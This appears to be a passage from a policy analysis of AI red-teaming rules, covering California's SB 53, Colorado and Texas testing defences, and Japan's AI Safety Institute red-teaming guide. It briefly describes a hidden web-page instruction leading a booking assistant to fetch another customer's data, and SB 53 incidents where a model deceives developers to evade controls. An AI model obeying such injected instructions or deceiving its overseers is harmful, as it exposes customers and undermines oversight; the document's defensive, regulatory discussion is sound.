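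By September, the bill no longer contained most of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a second analysis from that month, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators had removed the audits, simplified the disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee noted that the bill did not prescribe "any particular standards" for what developers disclosed.

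Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a "frontier AI framework", but it does not require red-teaming or any particular test. The framework describes how the company approaches, among other things, assessing dangerous capabilities and using third parties to evaluate risks. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

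SB 53 can still make red-teaming compulsory for a particular company, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework that outside experts will attack each new model before release, skipping that testing breaks the law and can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Because a company that promises less has less to comply with, the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to describe testing vaguely, although a visibly thin framework might hurt the company's reputation.

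Two of the law's definitions make exceptions for red-teaming without naming it. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a company can bring in red-teamers without first publishing a report. Developers must report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to evade their controls, but not if the deception happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, a successful red-team test could count as a reportable safety incident.

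SB 53 covers the subject of Case B, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If the company ran the test under its framework, the law would require it to publish a summary of the results. Case A is again outside the law's scope.

New York's RAISE Act, which also concerns frontier models, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 seems to have repeated SB 1047's requirement for replicable test records, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to SB 53. California dropped its audit requirement, but Illinois's new AI safety law requires an independent audit every year, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on state AI laws.

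### Red-teaming as a defence

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. It appears to have offered companies an affirmative defence. A company could escape liability by proving that it had found and cured a violation through adversarial testing or red teaming, as NIST defines or uses those terms, and that it otherwise followed a recognised risk framework such as NIST's.

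A company that does no red-teaming does not break this rule, but it loses one possible defense. A broad definition helps the company here, because more kinds of test can protect it. But NIST words its definition in several ways. Suppose a lender ran case A on a chatbot that helps decide who gets a loan, found discriminatory answers and fixed the problem. The exercise was red-teaming under NIST's glossary, which defines it as a structured effort to find flaws, but it may not have been under the passage in AI 600-1 about stress-testing safeguards, since the users attacked nothing.

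The lender would presumably have argued that "defines or uses" covers any wording NIST has published. The state could have replied that a defence should reward serious testing. The dispute might have mattered little in practice, because the defence seems also to have covered violations that a company found through user feedback or internal review. Case A could probably have qualified as such a violation.

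Texas's 2025 AI law, which took effect in January 2026, appears to contain a similar defence for violations that a company discovers through testing, including red-team testing. The law does not seem to tie the term to NIST's usage, so a Texas court would have to decide what counts as red-team testing.

No court will interpret Colorado's version, because the state never implemented the 2024 Act, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. Colorado repealed and replaced the Act on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, is narrower and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As of October 2026, its enforcement was suspended because of a lawsuit xAI had brought against the earlier law, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

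According to 葉, the new law requires companies to tell people when they use automated tools in important decisions, explain unfavourable results and offer a human review. Until 2030, companies also have 60 days to correct a violation, unless it was deliberate or repeated. Case A could help a company find discrimination before a customer or the attorney general does, but the law probably covers only some chatbots. It excludes certain natural-language tools and applies where a tool materially influences a decision about something like a job, a home or a loan. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives a discriminatory answer in casual conversation.

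## Japan's guide to red teaming

In September 2024, the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, published its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* for companies that want to red-team their AI products. The guide defines red teaming as a way to check whether an organisation's "response structure and countermeasures" for AI safety are effective, "in terms of how attackers attack AI systems". The institute kept this definition when it revised the guide in March 2025.

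Biden's order defined red-teaming as a structured search for flaws and mentioned adversarial methods only as common practice. The Japanese definition instead requires testers to take the attacker's viewpoint, so an ordinary search for errors does not qualify, however well organised. It also differs in having testers examine an organisation's defences as well as the AI system.

The guide does not define "response structure". The term presumably means the people and procedures that deal with an attack, because testers should report whether the system's operators noticed each successful attack, such as one that tricks a chatbot into revealing a secret.

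Because a test can flood the security logs, the institute also advises red teams to warn affected departments in advance and, if necessary, ask them to suppress alerts. But if staff know an attack is coming and their alerts are off, the test cannot show whether they would have noticed a real one.

In practice, the Japanese approach is closer to the American one than the definitions suggest. In the guide, the purpose of red teaming is to find a system's weaknesses from an attacker's perspective and then fix them, while the order's definition covers only finding them.

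### Why the whole system

Many companies sell products that send questions over the internet to a model that another company runs. The institute warns that such a product may be insecure even if the model is secure and its operator has tested it well, so red teams should test the whole system.

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on someone else's model and connects it to a customer database. A hostile instruction hidden in a web page might lead the assistant to fetch another customer's details. The model's developer could hardly have tested for this, because it has never seen the database.

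The Japanese guide is for both model developers and "AI providers", which Nimura (2025), in *Trends and risk of AI and how to mitigate them*, describes as companies that integrate models into their own software or services. The EU AI Act places its duty to do adversarial testing on the model's developer, which the EU calls the "provider".

Relying on someone else's model limits what a red team can do. The institute distinguishes tests by how much the testers know:

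- In a black-box test, they know nothing about the system's internal structure, like most outside attackers.
- In a white-box test, they know the structure well and can tailor their attacks to it.
- In a grey-box test, they know part of it.

A company that rents a commercial model can usually run only black-box tests on it, and the terms of service may limit the number of queries. The company can still run white-box tests on the components it wrote itself, so a single exercise often combines black-box and white-box tests.

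The guide also distinguishes between tests on the live product, on a staging copy that closely resembles it, and on the version developers are still working on. Attacks on the live product can slow the service for customers, and a system that learns from its users may also learn from the attacks. A copy avoids these problems, but the results may not match those from the live product.

### The 15 steps

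The guide divides a full exercise, which a company would normally run before release, into three stages:

1. **Planning and preparation (steps 1–5).** Managers approve the exercise and find the money and people. The team then studies the system, writes a plan, prepares the test environment and agrees whom to alert if something goes wrong.
2. **Planning and conducting attacks (steps 6–10).** The team works out what harm could occur and how an attacker might cause it. It then carries out the attacks, keeps records and asks for any weakened defences to be restored.
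3. **Reporting and improvement (steps 11–15).** The team analyses and reports its findings. The product's managers assess the effect on the business, plan improvements and check later that these worked, if necessary by repeating the test.

Testers first try a wide range of known attack techniques on the model, often with automated tools, to learn which ones work. Experts then check the results by hand, because the tools wrongly count many failed attacks as successes. Finally, the testers decide what damage to cause in this product, work backwards to an attack that might cause it, and try that attack on the whole system.

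The guide does not require every scenario to end in a real attack. The team decides beforehand whether to show that an attack is possible, gather evidence that it would probably work, or confirm that it works. It may assess some routes into the system only on paper. The guide leaves these choices to the company, so two companies could follow all 15 steps and test their products with very different rigour.

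The institute is stricter about staffing. Whoever plans and conducts the attacks needs strong expertise and must be independent of the manager responsible for the product. Specialists in the product's field, such as doctors and pharmacists for a healthcare system, should also take part. A company without enough skilled people can hire outsiders. The guide has no equivalent of NIST's general-public team.

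The institute recommends repeating red teaming periodically after release, and also after changes such as an update to the model or its standing instructions.

### Why one attempt proves little

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so an attack that fails in a test may succeed later, and vice versa. The institute therefore advises teams to decide in advance what counts as a successful attack and how many times to try each attack, but it does not recommend a number.

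The number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 1-in-50 chance of working. A team that tries it once has a 98% chance of missing it, and a team that tries it ten times still has an 82% chance. An attacker who tries it 200 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

The guide also warns that a system that withstands every attack in an exercise may still fail against a real one, because a red team has limited time and resources. This matters for any law that relies on red-team results, since an exercise can prove that a weakness exists but cannot rule out weaknesses the team missed.

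### A security method with a broad aim

The guide takes its method from security, but it treats security as only one of six elements of AI safety. The others are human-centredness (respect for human rights and for people's varied ideas of well-being), safety (from physical, mental and other harm), fairness, privacy and transparency.

The institute connects the two by treating social harms as outcomes an attacker might try to cause. In its fairness example, testers check the training data for bias, try to get the model to give an unfair answer, and see whether that answer gets through the product's filters to a user. They follow much the same steps to look for leaks of personal data.

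The institute's separate guide to evaluating AI safety originally listed ten aspects to examine. The red-teaming guide calls seven of them essential when a team works out what could go wrong: toxic output, misinformation, fairness, risky or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness.

This approach works less well when harm can occur without an attacker. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide tells teams to consider users who come across harmful information by accident, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with the guide's own definition. An annex lists seven example risks, two of which involve no malice. In one, an administrator uploads a document that users should not see, and in the other, garbled or mistaken input makes the system unstable.

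Case A, in which ordinary users look for discriminatory answers from a chatbot, fits the guide poorly for the same reason. The users are not imagining an attacker or testing any defence, although the institute counts fairness as part of AI safety. The nearest example in the annex is a risk of discriminatory statements caused by "fraudulent input". The users' findings could still help a red team at step 6, when it works out what might go wrong.

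Case B, in which specialists test whether an unreleased model would help someone make a biological weapon, fits the purpose of the red-teaming guide. The specialists are checking what a malicious person could obtain, and the institute's summary of its evaluation guide counts information about terrorism and crime as toxic output. But the red-teaming guide covers systems that contain a language model, not a model on its own. Questioning the model alone would resemble the first part of step 8, which the institute treats as preparation for attacking the whole product.

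### Where the guide came from

For conventional red teaming, the guide refers readers to SP 800-115, NIST's 2008 manual on testing the security of information systems. The institute reasons that an AI system is a kind of information system, so AI red teaming extends conventional red teaming. Sinha and colleagues made a similar argument a year later. SP 800-115 also divides a test into planning, execution and follow-up, much like the guide's three stages, but this is such an obvious structure that the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing.

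Both versions of the guide list NIST's AI 600-1 as a reference, but not Biden's order or the EU AI Act. The institute therefore knew of NIST's descriptions of red-teaming, which were published two months before the guide's first version. The closest match is AI 600-1's phrase about stress-testing safeguards, which resembles the guide's emphasis on checking countermeasures. But the guide cites a source for most of its other definitions and none for red teaming, so nothing shows that the institute borrowed the idea.

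The list also includes the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Japan launched the process behind it in May 2023, while chairing the G7, and the group published the code on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order. Under the code, developers should find and reduce risks before and after release through a mix of internal and independent external testing. The code gives red-teaming as an example of a suitable method. Developers should also include red-team results in public reports on their systems.

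The Hiroshima code uses the term "red-teaming" without defining it. The term's appearance is weak evidence of American influence, since the United States helped negotiate the code, which was published on the same day as the US executive order on AI. The Japanese guide cites Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process as part of its background and describes a method for red-teaming, which the code does not.

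### The 2025 trial

The institute revised the guide after testing its own advice on a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The system looks up relevant documents and passes them to a language model to help it answer. The worked example is an office chatbot that draws on a company's internal records. Such a system can leak a confidential document or repeat false information that someone has planted in its files, even if nobody has tampered with the model.

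The institute ran this trial because the attack stage takes a lot of expertise and companies needed more practical guidance on it. It put what it learned into the annex and a set of sample reports. The annex recommends trying the same attack several times and notes that there is no fixed procedure for adapting a general attack to a particular product.

The guide also suggests a simple way to rank risks. A team scores each one from 1 to 3 on both the attack's feasibility and its impact, then adds the two scores. A total of 5 or 6 calls for action on the current system, while a 2 calls for none. Companies can use another method.

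The worked example shows how to run an exercise, but not how often such systems fail. According to Nimura's slides, the institute put a misfiled confidential document and a tainted one into the example so that the attack would succeed. The example also rates the required level of fairness as low and gives fairness little weight when ranking risks. That may be reasonable for an office chatbot, but it shows how easily a company could set aside the concern behind case A.

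In August 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute still listed the March 2025 version of its red-teaming guide as the latest. A month earlier, it had updated its separate evaluation guide to cover AI agents, which plan and act with some independence. Under the updated guide, evaluators should check whether they can observe and control what an agent does, for example when it deletes files or sends information to other systems. The red-teaming guide's seven essential aspects do not include this check, although a team could add it.

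### Legal force

The guide is advice that companies are not legally required to follow. The institute is part of a government technology agency, and its role is to support safety work rather than to regulate.

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024, do not make the guide binding either. Nimura writes that businesses "must refer to" these guidelines, whereas the institute's own guides "can effectively support" testing. Despite the word "must", the same slide describes the guidelines as recommendations. The red-teaming guide takes its definitions of an AI system and of AI safety from the guidelines.

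Japan's AI law of May 2025 mainly promotes the development and use of AI. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and offer advice, but the law contains no fines and does not seem to require any particular test. A customer could still require red teaming in a supplier's contract, and the institute suggests that businesses consult the guide when they buy AI systems.

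In July 2026 the cabinet revised its AI policy guidelines and called for the institute to become much more capable, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026). The cabinet was responding to the growing threat of cyberattacks as AI improves. This focus is closer to the guide's origins in security than to its wider concerns about fairness and human rights.
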